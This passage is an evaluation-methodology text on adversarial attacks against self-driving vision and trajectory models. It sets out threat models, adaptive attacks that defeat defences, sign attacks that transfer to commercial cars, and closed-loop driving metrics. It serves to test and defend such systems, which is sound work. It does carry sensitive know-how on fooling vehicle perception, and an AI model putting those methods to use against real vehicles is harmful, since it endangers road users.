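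It makes sense to test first without a detectability constraint. If a strong search finds no successful attacks, requiring them to escape an observer's notice can't give the attacker more options. If it does find some, the evaluator can apply the constraint for each observer in turn and report how many attacks remain. The timing of detection also matters, because a poster that works only until the next inspection might be harmless to a bus route that starts the following month but is a serious threat to a robotaxi due in ten minutes.

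## Fixing what the attacker knows

A vehicle's plausibility checks are only one thing an attacker may know about. Papers usually describe all of an attacker's knowledge with one label, such as white-box or black-box. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) object that researchers use these labels to mean slightly different things, and they list the separate facts an attacker may or may not have. The table adapts their list to driving and adds the last two rows, because a vehicle contains more than the attacked model and the scene around it keeps changing.

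| Item | What the evaluator states | What the attacker gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The type of network and its input size | A closer surrogate |
| Weights | The exact parameters of the version in the car | Exact gradients |
| Training data | The same data, similar public data or none | A surrogate that makes similar mistakes |
| Outputs | What he can observe, and how often | Improvement by trial and error |
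| Defence | Its method, its settings and the distribution of any random numbers it draws | A search that takes the defence into account |
| Rest of the driving software | The tracker, predictor, planner and their thresholds | Errors that survive the later stages |
| The scene as it will unfold | The vehicle's speed and route, and what other traffic will do | An attack computed in advance |

A threat model can deny the attacker one kind of knowledge while granting another. *DTP-Attack*, by Li and colleagues, describes a black-box attacker who knows nothing about the predictor's architecture or weights. But its search tests each candidate path by comparing the forecast with the path the car will actually take over the next three to six seconds. A real attacker would have to guess how the scene will develop. *Beyond Crash* (2026) makes nearly the opposite choice. Its attacker drives ahead of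 the victim with a large screen on the back of his car, and infers the likely design of the victim's driving model from public information and the make and model of the victim's car. He can't see the driving model's live output or the planned route, so he estimates the victim's behaviour with his own cameras or LiDAR.

Even in the outputs row, attacks labelled "black-box" can differ. *DTP-Attack* allows 1,000 queries per scene, while *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on networks that drive directly from camera images, allows none, and the attacker can only practise on surrogates. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), in which a camouflaged car seems to cut in front of the victim, describes one attacker with full access to the victim's perception model and another who transfers the camouflage from a surrogate to an unknown driving system.

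### For and against full access

Attackers can sometimes get a vehicle's code and weights, although the usual objection to white-box tests is that nobody at the roadside has them. OpenPilot and Apollo are public, and Chen, Wang and colleagues ran gradient-based attacks on OpenPilot's own driving model in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). An attacker can also buy a car and take it apart. According to Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Tencent's Keen Security Lab reverse-engineered a Tesla, found weaknesses in its lane detection, and set off its wipers by showing noise on a screen in front of the car. Athalye and colleagues think any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm, and query the model.

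This argument supports white-box testing for a security claim, because it concerns what real attackers can find out. Its strength depends on the vehicle. The public can't buy most robotaxis, and public code doesn't reveal the weights a particular fleet uses.

For a worst-case claim, white-box access gives the search its best chance of finding the worst input in the allowed set. Extra knowledge, like a larger budget, can't weaken the best possible attack.

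The case against white-box testing is strong for security claims, which depend partly on whether anyone outside the laboratory could repeat the search. An attack that needs exact gradients may be useless to someone who has only a surrogate model. A later test on commercial cars found a transfer rate of only 6.67%. Reporting a white-box failure as the risk on the road can therefore overstate that risk many times over. But if a strong white-box search finds no failure, the result supports both claims.

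### What a query costs

A black-box test needs a stated number of queries and a description of what each one returns. *DTP-Attack* uses the least informative kind of answer, a yes or no. Its search runs as follows:

1. Try random paths near the original until one fools the predictor.
2. Move that path towards the original for as long as it still works.
3. Take a random step sideways, which keeps the distance from the original about the same, and shrink the step if the attack stops working.
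4. Take another step towards the original, again shrinking it if necessary.
5. Repeat the last two steps until progress stops or the search reaches its limit.

"Yes" means the forecast error exceeds a threshold. For an attack meant to make a car seem to change direction, for example, the forecast must be off by an average of more than 2 metres to the chosen side. This search produced the success rates of 41% to 81% given earlier. A version that aimed for any large error multiplied the ADE by 1.9 to 4.2.

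The paper gives a budget of 1,000 queries per scene and a limit of 1,000 rounds. Each round tests at least two paths, so the limits differ. In one published example, the search used 2,007 queries. Most of the improvement came within about 300 queries, so the discrepancy may not affect the success rates much, but another team couldn't reproduce the budget without knowing which limit applied.

The yes-or-no answer also understates what the attacker knows. The program computes it from the full forecast and the car's true future, so the exact error is already available. On the road, the attacker might get only a yes-or-no answer, by seeing whether the victim brakes, but braking also depends on the tracker and the planner.

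Querying a moving car this way is impractical. For a predictor that takes two seconds of history, testing 1,000 paths would take at least 33 minutes of driving, and the surrounding traffic would have to repeat exactly each time. The attack is plausible if the attacker can run his own copy of the predictor, perhaps on hardware from a car he bought. The threat model should then state that he has the copy and explain why he can't read its weights.

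A query limit can also restrict the perturbation without the evaluator noticing. SimBA, which Chen and colleagues tested, changes one pixel or one simple pattern at a time by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, and keeps the change if the model becomes less confident in the right answer. After $T$ steps, the L2 norm of the total change is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, 1,000 steps can't produce a change larger than about 6.3. If the threat model allows a norm of 10 but the query limit stops the attack at 1,000 steps, the attack can't use the whole perturbation budget.

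Limits on the attacker's computation are harder to justify than limits on queries. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. An attacker can leave his own computer running overnight, but each query to a real car requires driving past it and may attract attention. Evaluators should therefore limit queries to the target but not computation on surrogate models.

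### Traffic signs for a car nobody could look inside

Morgulis and colleagues tried to make a production car's traffic-sign recognition system misread speed limits, without having access to its model. The system worked only while the car was moving, so they couldn't improve their signs by querying it in a laboratory.

The researchers trained two surrogate classifiers on public photographs of German speed-limit signs and used them to generate about 1,500 altered signs. They displayed these on a television screen and photographed them from various angles, at distances of 7 to 15 metres. A third classifier with a different architecture stood in for the car. They kept only signs that fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. About 100 signs passed, and the researchers chose a smaller set by hand to print.

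The researchers then drove the car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track and read the recognition system's output from the vehicle's internal network. About 40% of the signs fooled the system, and did so on almost every lap. That count includes cases where the system unexpectedly froze for about a minute. The researchers counted an attack as a failure if the car ignored the sign, even though that result would satisfy an attacker who wanted to hide a speed limit.

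This 2019 result shows that an attacker did not need white-box access to fool at least one commercial system. The 40% transfer rate applies only to signs that passed a demanding selection. Before adding that step, the team had expected fewer than 5% to transfer. An attacker can make the same selection, so the higher figure is legitimate, but readers need to know that the signs were selected from 1,500 candidates.

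A low transfer rate may also give little protection if the attacker can try several signs. If each of 20 signs has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Signs from the same surrogate tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers this chance.

The choice of surrogate can determine the outcome of a transfer test. A surrogate with the target's architecture and training data represents a well-informed attacker, even one who never sees the target's weights. The evaluator should report the surrogate's architecture, training data, and accuracy on unmodified inputs, as well as the number of surrogates tried. If the team tried five surrogates and reported the one whose attacks worked best on the target, it used the target's outputs to choose, so the query count should include those trials.

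### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how the defence works. Without an adaptive attack, a test may only show that the defence makes a particular search program fail.

Bit-depth reduction shows how this happens. Suppose the software rounds every brightness value down to a multiple of 16. Pixels at 120 and 121 both become 112, so a tiny change has no effect, the gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. But the failure is still there. Raising the pixel by 8 steps, from 120 to 128, raises its rounded value by 16, from 112 to 128, so the defence doubles the change that reaches the model while keeping PGD from finding it.

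Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients. Their remedy keeps the defence $g$ in place when running the model $f$ but ignores it when computing the direction of the next step. If $g$ leaves most images nearly unchanged, then

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the current attacked image. For a defence that resizes or pads each image at random, they average the gradient over many random draws, as the designer of a poster does over viewing conditions. Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of those completely and one partially.

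Defence papers then began to include adaptive attacks, but this helped less than expected. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen newer defences and broke all of them with known tools, even though almost all had faced an adaptive attack in the original paper. The original researchers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adapting an attack to a defence cannot be automated. An evaluator who reports an adaptive attack should therefore describe which part of the defence it targets and how.

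In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences against patches on objects, using pedestrian detection. Two of them, SAC and PAD, find the patch in the image and remove it. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, but PAD held up well. Zheng and colleagues explain that PAD uses a large, complex segmentation model, which makes it difficult to optimise an attack through its gradients. This resembles obfuscated gradients, so PAD may have held up partly because the attacks searched poorly for an effective patch. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, and in their tests with printed patches it sometimes mistook people for patches.

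### The OpenPilot and YOLO defences

Chen and colleagues tested defences on two driving tasks. OpenPilot's model estimated the distance to the car ahead, and YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, was used to detect stop signs. For the distance task, the attacks changed only the part of the image showing that car.

In the table, a positive error means the model placed the car too far away, and a negative error means too close. The first error column gives results under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The second gives results under random noise, which barely affected the undefended model, so the errors there mostly reflect harm done by the defence itself. The stop-sign score is mean average precision out of 100 under the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack.

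| Defence | Error within 20 m, Auto-PGD | Error at 60–80 m, random noise | Stop-sign score | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 0.1 m | 73 | – |
| Median blur | 25.6 m | −1.9 m | 85 | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 m | −24.2 m | 76 | About 20 ms |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.9 m | −2.6 m | 74 | About 20 ms |
| Retraining on a mix of attacks | 5.8 m | −43.0 m | 89 | None |
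| Contrastive learning | – | – | 76–80 | None |
| Repair with a diffusion model | 5.0 m | −5.3 m | 98 | 1–2 s |

Contrastive learning trains the detector to represent altered versions of the same image similarly. The researchers applied it only to the stop-sign task. Diffusion repair uses an image-generating model to reconstruct a clean picture.

Three defences cut the close-range error from 34.5 metres to 5 or 6, but each had a serious drawback. Random transformations made a distant car seem about 24 metres too close, which could cause needless braking. The diffusion repair is too slow, since a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres in the time it takes to process one image. The retrained model had an error of 43 metres on distant cars under random noise. The researchers attribute this to a loss of long-range accuracy, but the same model was off by less than 1.5 metres at that distance under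 the other three attacks, so the figure needs a better explanation. Retraining on a single attack could also make a model more vulnerable to others. A stop-sign detector trained only on simulated sticker attacks scored 41 under the fast gradient sign method, compared with 73 for the undefended detector.

The paper does not describe any attack that was recomputed against a defended model. The attacker knew the original model's weights but behaved as if the defence did not exist, so the gains in the table are evidence only about an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

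An adaptive test would be simple for most of these defences. For the retrained models, the tester only has to rerun the PGD search on the new weights. For the blur and the reduced brightness levels, the tester can ignore the defence when computing gradients, and for the random transformations, average the gradients over many draws. Athalye and colleagues had already broken the randomisation method that Chen and colleagues cite, reducing an image classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Nobody has shown that randomisation would also fail to protect OpenPilot's distance estimates, but that is the obvious thing to check.

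Diffusion repair is harder to attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks that ignore the defence when computing gradients work much less well against it, because a diffusion model changes even clean images considerably. But when *FlowPure* (2025) tested similar repair methods on small photographs using better gradients, accuracy fell to 43% on one dataset and below 17% on another. Defences that need less compute can lose even more. On images of web pages, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured 40% accuracy with JPEG compression as the defence, and 8% once the attacker accounted for the compression.

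In the stop-sign test, Auto-PGD should have been stronger than random noise or the single-step attack, but the undefended detector scored 95 under Auto-PGD, 73 under the single-step attack and 70 with random noise. Athalye and colleagues treat a single-step attack beating an iterative one as a sign that the iterative search got stuck. Different perturbation budgets could also explain the order. Either way, the score of 95 is weak evidence of worst-case performance, and raising it to 99 is almost no evidence that a defence works.

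### Withholding one item at a time

A single test can't separate the effects of the different items of knowledge, but a series can. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) did something similar for nine image defences, which it tested against black-box attackers of increasing strength. For a driving module, the series could run like this:

1. Give the attacker all seven items and run an adaptive white-box search. Use several attacks and count a case as a failure if any of them works. Two attacks that each succeed in 30 of 100 cases may together succeed in 60.
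2. Run random noise, a single-step attack and a black-box attack within the same budget. If one of them does more damage than the white-box search, improve that search before going on.
3. Withhold one item and give the attacker the best substitute he could realistically get, such as a surrogate for the weights or a forecast for the scene. Repeat the search and report the drop in percentage points. Then restore the item and withhold the next.
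4. Withhold together all the items that the attacker in the security claim would lack, and report that result as well.

The last step is necessary because an attacker can sometimes use one item in place of another. In the 2022 tests on trajectory predictors, a search that used the predicted paths did about as much damage as one with full access. A test that withheld only the weights would have suggested that secrecy gives no protection. An attacker who also lacks the outputs has to rely on transfer, which was much weaker against one of the predictors.

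Suppose an attack succeeds in 80% of cases when the attacker has full knowledge, 76% when the attacker doesn't know how other traffic will move, and 25% when the attacker doesn't know the defence. These results would show that the attacker hardly needs to predict the traffic, and that most of the protection comes from keeping the defence secret. The evaluator would then have to explain who could learn the secret, for example by buying a car, and whether the operator could change the defence before anyone exploited what they had learned.

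## Defining success by what the vehicle does

An attack succeeds at the component level if it causes an error in the attacked module, and at the system level if it makes the whole vehicle behave unsafely or unlawfully, such as by hitting a pedestrian or running a stop sign. An attack that makes a detector miss an object in 80% of frames has an 80% success rate at the component level, but it may do the vehicle no harm. Most early studies of attacks on camera detectors measured only component-level success, although their stated motivation was dangerous driving.

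### Five stop-sign attacks and no violations

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a vehicle run the sign. They used three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) in five pairings with four detectors. No code was available for the attacks, so the team rebuilt two and used sign images from the inventors of the third. They printed the signs at full size, placed them at the roadside and filmed them from the driving lane, from 4 to 45 metres away. From this footage they calculated how often each detector found each sign in nine distance bands.

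They then drove a simulated vehicle towards a simulated stop sign. At each distance, a program deleted detections at the rate measured on the real sign. The remaining detections went through a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot. The team made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), which are common speeds on roads with stop signs.

| Attack | Detector | Frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over distance | Runs in which the vehicle crossed the stop line |
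|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The attacks had an average component-level success rate of about 45%, yet the vehicle never ran the stop sign. The tracker always registered the sign while the vehicle still had room to stop. A tracker deletes an object only after the detector misses it in several consecutive frames (six in the Apollo setting the team later tried). At 30 mph the vehicle needs about 15 metres to stop, and at 15 to 20 metres YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames. If misses are independent, the chance of six in a row is $0.096^6$, or less than one in a million.

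### The distances that matter

The system-critical range is the range of distances from an object, such as a stop sign, at which a missed detection can still change what the vehicle does. Its lower limit is the minimum braking distance. Within that distance, a vehicle that has tracked the sign is already braking, and one that hasn't can't stop in time. The upper limit is the distance at which the detector begins to find an unaltered sign, since an attacker gains nothing by hiding a sign that the detector wouldn't detect anyway.

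For a vehicle at speed $v$ that can brake at $a$, the lower limit is

$$d_{\min} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 mph, which is 13.4 metres per second, and with braking at 6 m/s²,

$$d_{\min} = \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 15 \text{ metres}$$

This assumes that the brakes act at once. A delay of half a second would add 6.7 metres.

The upper limit of the system-critical range depends on the detector. YOLOv5 found an unaltered sign in 52% of frames at 30 to 35 metres and in none beyond 40 metres. Wang and colleagues' averages for this detector stop at 35 metres, so the range at 30 mph runs from about 15 to 35 metres, which the vehicle crosses in a second and a half. The lower limit is about 10 metres at 25 mph and about 20 metres at 35 mph.

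Much of RP2's 71.2% average success rate comes from outside the system-critical range. The average gives equal weight to all nine distance bands, including the five beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign. Within the system-critical range, the researchers report a success rate of only 33.1%.

Even the 33.1% figure overstates the effect of the stickers, because YOLOv2 often misses the unaltered sign too. If those misses count as successes, the unaltered sign scores 66% over all distances and 32% within the range. The stickers therefore added about five percentage points to the first score and less than one to the second. The 33.1% also includes misses at 5 to 10 metres, which is closer than the braking distance at 25 mph. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 missed the attacked sign in 45% of frames and the unaltered one in 49%, so the stickers did not help the attacker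 at those distances.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still cites this study as evidence that attacks with over 70% misdetection can fail to affect driving. The conclusion is correct, but the reason in this example is simpler than the tracker, because most of the misdetections would have happened without the attack.

### What a better-aimed attack did

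Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks under the name SysAdv. They changed two things about the simulated signs used in the search for a pattern:

- They used only the image sizes that a sign has within the system-critical range.
- They matched how often each size occurs on a real approach. Earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common. But a sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so at a steady speed the number of frames at width $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$. A sign is about 20 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it is about 40 pixels wide.

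The table shows the effect on FTE and YOLOv5.

| Distance | Missed, unaltered sign | Missed, original attack | Missed, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47% |
| 20–25 m | 1% | 12% | 93% |
| 25–30 m | 11% | 52% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 48% | 96% | 100% |

At 35 mph, where the braking distance is about 20 metres, the vehicle now ran the stop sign in every run. At 30 mph it did so in 80% of runs. At 25 mph the vehicle would run the sign only if it still failed to detect it at 10 to 15 metres, where the attack hardly worked. It always stopped at that speed until the researchers added a further adjustment, which made it run the sign in 10% of runs.

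With both changes, the violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 70% over six combinations of attack, detector and speed. With only one, it rose to 20% or 28%, depending on the change. The researchers excluded three other combinations because the vehicle did not reliably stop for an unaltered sign. These exclusions are hard to reconcile with their first test, in which they reported no violations at any of the three speeds, with or without an attack.

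A small change in an attack's average success rate can hide a large change in how dangerous it is. Correcting only the mix of sign sizes raised RP2's success over all distances from 71.2% to 74.2%, but it raised violations at 25 mph from zero to 90%. The extra misses came at distances that mattered for violations, with the miss rate between 15 and 20 metres rising from 65% to 99%.

The original result was weak evidence that stickers on stop signs are harmless, because the attacks were not designed around the system-critical range. An evaluator who finds no system-level effect should redesign the attack for that range before drawing a conclusion.

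Some unmodified attacks affected the simulated vehicle. It hit a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt printed to hide its wearer from a detector in 47% of runs on average, and in 82% with a redesigned shirt. Under the unmodified FTE attack, the vehicle also committed violations at 35 mph when it could brake at only 3.4 m/s², in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. Gentler braking moves the lower limit of the range out to 36 metres, where YOLOv5 often misses an unaltered sign too. The researchers report no runs without an attack for the T-shirt or the gentler braking, so the share of these failures that the attacks caused is unknown.

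The simulation may also have made some attacks look weaker than they are. It deleted each detection independently, which makes long runs of misses too rare, and ten runs without a violation are too few to rule out occasional violations. Still, the study is good evidence that an average miss rate can't predict whether a vehicle will stop.

### How rare whole-vehicle tests were

The stop-sign studies were typical of their time. Shen and colleagues classified 63 attack and defence evaluations from work up to 2021 and found that only 16 (25%) measured effects on driving. For camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7%. By comparison, researchers had tested the complete system for all the drone attacks in a similar survey, and for 94% of the attacks on speech recognition and speaker identification.

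Cost explains part of the gap. A fully equipped test vehicle costs around $250,000, and a successful attack could wreck it. Shen and colleagues therefore built a shared simulation platform and used it to test three stop-sign attacks at speeds of 10 to 30 mph in different weather and light. Two of them, RP2 and SIB, never caused a violation. The third, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but made the vehicle run the sign only at 10 mph.

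This reverses the SysAdv result, in which higher speeds helped the attacker. ShapeShifter worked best at close range, and a vehicle at 10 mph can stop in about 2 metres, so missed detections at close range still mattered. The slow vehicle also spent more frames at close range, which gave the tracker time to drop the sign. A test at a single speed could therefore rank two attacks in the wrong order.

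To check the simulator, the researchers compared its detection results for ShapeShifter with those from 20 drives past a real printed sign. The average correlation was 0.75. This supports using the simulator for that type of attack, but it doesn't validate the simulated braking or steering. Several of them also worked on the 2023 study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

### A car that remembers the sign

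Commercial cars can have a longer memory than the trackers in these simulations. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested RP2, SIB and FTE on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each attack on two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars.

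Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, including one car that recognised both. This gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two combinations worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models in the original papers.

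Neither average describes the risk to a particular driver. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from the vulnerable model has two designs that worked every time, while one who targets another model has no such design. Every car of a vulnerable model may fail in the same way, so an evaluator should report results for each model and function separately.

The researchers also found a behaviour they call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four car models kept the sign in memory until they passed that spot, however long that took, whereas a typical tracker drops an object within three seconds.

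Memory of this kind makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. To hide a sign, an attack must work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect and store it. To make a false sign appear, it needs to work only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds independently with probability $p$ at each, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^m \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^m$$

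Suppose an approach consists of 20 independent moments, and a hiding attack must succeed at all of them while an appearing attack must succeed at least once. A hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each moment then succeeds overall in $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of approaches. An appearing attack that succeeds 10% of the time at each moment succeeds overall in $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Ranking the two by component-level success would put the hiding attack first.

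The same reversal appears in the researchers' calculations for real attacks. With full access to the detector, SIB's hiding attack fooled it in 87% of frames, about three times the rate for SIB's appearing attack. With memorisation included, SIB's estimated success rate was 45% for hiding and 88% for appearing. The success rates for hiding with RP2 and FTE fell from 57% and 48% of frames to an estimated 7% and 5% of approaches.

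These estimates treat each moment as independent, but successive frames of one approach are not independent. In the extreme case, if every moment in an approach had the same outcome, the hiding attack in the example would succeed in 90% of approaches and the appearing attack in 10%. In the commercial test, all three runs of each combination had the same result, which suggests that the outcome depended more on the car and the pattern than on chance.

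An average over distance can also overstate an attack's success. An attack that always works at only 18 of 20 moments in an approach averages 90%, but a car with spatial memory will always detect the sign. An evaluator can avoid both problems by measuring success per complete approach.

Test speed also affects the result. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 5 seconds at 25 mph. If it needs one second to store a sign, it has about 22 chances at the lower speed and about 4 at the higher. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time, and these chances are independent, it would hide the sign throughout 10% of slow approaches and 66% of fast ones. The car park's speed limit may therefore have made the cars look harder to fool than they would be on a road.

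Spatial memorisation can't fully explain the low success rate. The attacks fooled only one car, which did memorise signs, and they always failed against the only car that did not. Poor transfer from the public detectors may explain many of the failures. The test checked only the dashboard display, which is closer to real use than a count of missed frames but does not show whether any car would have driven through a junction.

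### Closed-loop results for end-to-end models

End-to-end models, the single networks that drive directly from sensor data, need closed-loop tests because small steering errors can build up over a drive.

*AD²* tests two of these models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator on a busy 1.1-kilometre route. The attacks corrupt only the camera images. They imitate blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser and coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and they add false objects to the image within a small L-infinity budget.

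The test uses CARLA's standard driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. The table shows selected results.

| Model and attack | Route completed | Combined penalty | Driving score | Average distance from lane centre |
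|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, no attack | 100% | 1 | 100 | 0.23 m |
| Transfuser, blur in every frame | 65% | 0.002 | 0.1 | 1.47 m |
| Transfuser, severe stripes in every frame | 0.3% | 1 | 0.3 | 1.04 m |
| Transfuser, severe stripes in every fourth frame | 100% | 1 | 100 | 0.17 m |
| Interfuser, no attack | 74% | 1 | 74 | 0.14 m |
| Interfuser, blur in every frame | 9% | 0.16 | 1.5 | 5.13 m |
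| Interfuser, moderate stripes in every frame | 100% | 1 | 100 | 0.19 m |

Continuous blur made both models undrivable, and this result is convincing because every measure got much worse. The smaller differences are less reliable. Interfuser scored higher with moderate stripes than without an attack, because in the unattacked run it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. In another test, false objects in every fourth frame reduced Transfuser's score to 1, while the same attack in every frame left it at 23. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on which parts of the scene an attack happens to cover at a critical moment. With only one route, a single red light can change a score by 30%, so the evaluator can't separate chance effects from real differences in robustness.

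The combined score also doesn't show what went wrong. Under severe stripes in every frame, Transfuser stalled after about 3 metres and so committed no offences. Under blur, it kept driving and repeatedly hit things or broke rules, yet both runs scored close to zero. Likewise, a car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian and runs a red light scores $100 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 35$, the same as a car that stops safely after 35% of the route.

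The measure also has to fit the attacker's goal. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tests three driving models against attacks meant to stop the car and attacks meant to steer it off course, using measures such as route completion and lane infractions. If the car stops in its lane, its route completion is zero whichever attack was used, but only the attack meant to stop it has succeeded.

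### Measures for a complete vehicle

The evaluator should report the following measures separately, even when a benchmark also combines them into one score.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Share of runs with an impact, what the vehicle hit and how fast | A stalled vehicle may have none |
| Rule violations | Share of runs with an offence and, for stop signs, the distance past the line | Stopping 20 centimetres late counts the same as driving straight through |
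| Hard braking | Peak deceleration and time above a stated limit | An emergency stop for a real obstacle is correct |
| Lane departure | Greatest distance outside the lane, and for how long | An average over the route dilutes a brief swerve |
| Loss of progress | Route completed and time spent stationary without a reason | Cautious driving can cause a timeout without an attack |
| Time to harm | Seconds from the start of the attack to the first dangerous event | The number means little without the response time of whoever could intervene |

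*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a similar breakdown, treating a high rate of blocked runs as a sign of a frozen vehicle and frequent driving off the road or away from the route as a sign of a hijacked one. An attacker who wants to strand a robotaxi in traffic succeeds when the run is blocked, so the evaluator shouldn't treat a blocked run as a mild failure by default.

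Hard braking should have its own row because a vehicle can avoid a collision in the simulator and still endanger the car behind it. This is the likely harm from a false object or a false forecast, such as the predicted lane change that required braking at 12 m/s². A simulation with no following traffic would record that braking as a safe stop.

Time to harm links the vehicle's behaviour to the observers in the threat model. For example, the dirty road patch study compared this time with a driver's reaction time.

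The evaluator also has to subtract whatever would have happened without the attack. Closed-loop runs differ slightly even when nobody interferes, and the differences grow as the drive goes on. Teymoorianfard and colleagues therefore measure excess deviation. With $D_t^{\text{att}}$ and $D_t^{\text{clean}}$ for the deviation from the reference at step $t$ with and without the attack, the excess is

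$$e_t = D_t^{\text{att}} - D_t^{\text{clean}}$$

An attack succeeds if the average of $e_t$ exceeds a threshold over some unbroken stretch of at least $w$ steps. Suppose the threshold is 1 metre. If the car drifts 1.2 metres from its reference path under attack and 0.4 metres without the attack, the excess is 0.8 metres and the attack fails. Requiring an unbroken stretch prevents a single noisy step from counting as a success, and it also detects a swerve that an average over the whole drive would hide.

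This kind of subtraction suits continuous measures such as distance from the lane centre. For collisions and violations, the evaluator can compare their rates in matched runs with and without the attack.

### When testing the module alone is enough

A component-level test can sometimes make a whole-vehicle test of an attack unnecessary. Suppose the detector still finds a pedestrian in nearly every frame of the system-critical range under the strongest hiding attack. The tracker will then keep tracking the pedestrian, so the evaluator has little reason to simulate hundreds of drives to confirm that the vehicle stops. This reasoning applies only to attacks that act through missed detections, because another attack might shift the pedestrian's apparent position by a metre without changing the detection rate.

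Testers can also use component-level results to build a realistic simulation. Wang and colleagues could test printed signs in simulated traffic because they had first measured the detection rate at each distance; a single average would not have been enough. A supplier that sells the same detector to several manufacturers can give them the same breakdown by distance, including the miss rate for unaltered objects. Each manufacturer can then use the results for the range of distances that fits its own vehicles' brakes and speeds.

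The module's results also help explain a safe outcome. If an attacked vehicle stops at the sign, its detector may have resisted the attack, or the detector may have failed while the tracker kept the sign from earlier frames. The difference matters when the software changes. Wang and colleagues tried one tracker that keeps an object for 40 missed frames and another that drops it after 6. At 20 frames per second, switching from the first to the second would cut the time an undetected object is kept from 2 seconds to 0.3, and detector failures that had been harmless could start to cause violations.

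## Running the test and reporting it

When an attack fails, the search may have been poor. The evaluator can't remove this doubt but can reduce it by checking the search before trusting its result.

### Checking that the attack was strong enough

Carlini and colleagues collected the standard checks in 2019, when researchers had already found mistakes in the evaluations of most proposed defences. The main ones are:

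- Use searches of different kinds. PGD and its close variants tend to fail for the same reasons, so running five of them adds little. A search that reads only the model's outputs doesn't depend on gradients.
- Restart from at least ten random points. If a single start finds an existing failure 30% of the time, ten independent starts find it 97% of the time.
- Double the number of iterations. If the success rate rises, the search had not finished. On small colour photographs with a budget of 8 brightness steps, gradient attacks usually settle within 100 to 1,000 iterations, but one case needed a million.
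- Raise the budget until the attack always succeeds. An attacker who may change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture plain grey. If a detector still "finds" the car in a grey frame, the test has a bug.
- Compare the gradient search with the weaker ones case by case, because an average can conceal failures that only an output-only search or random changes found. Such failures are a sign of hidden gradients.

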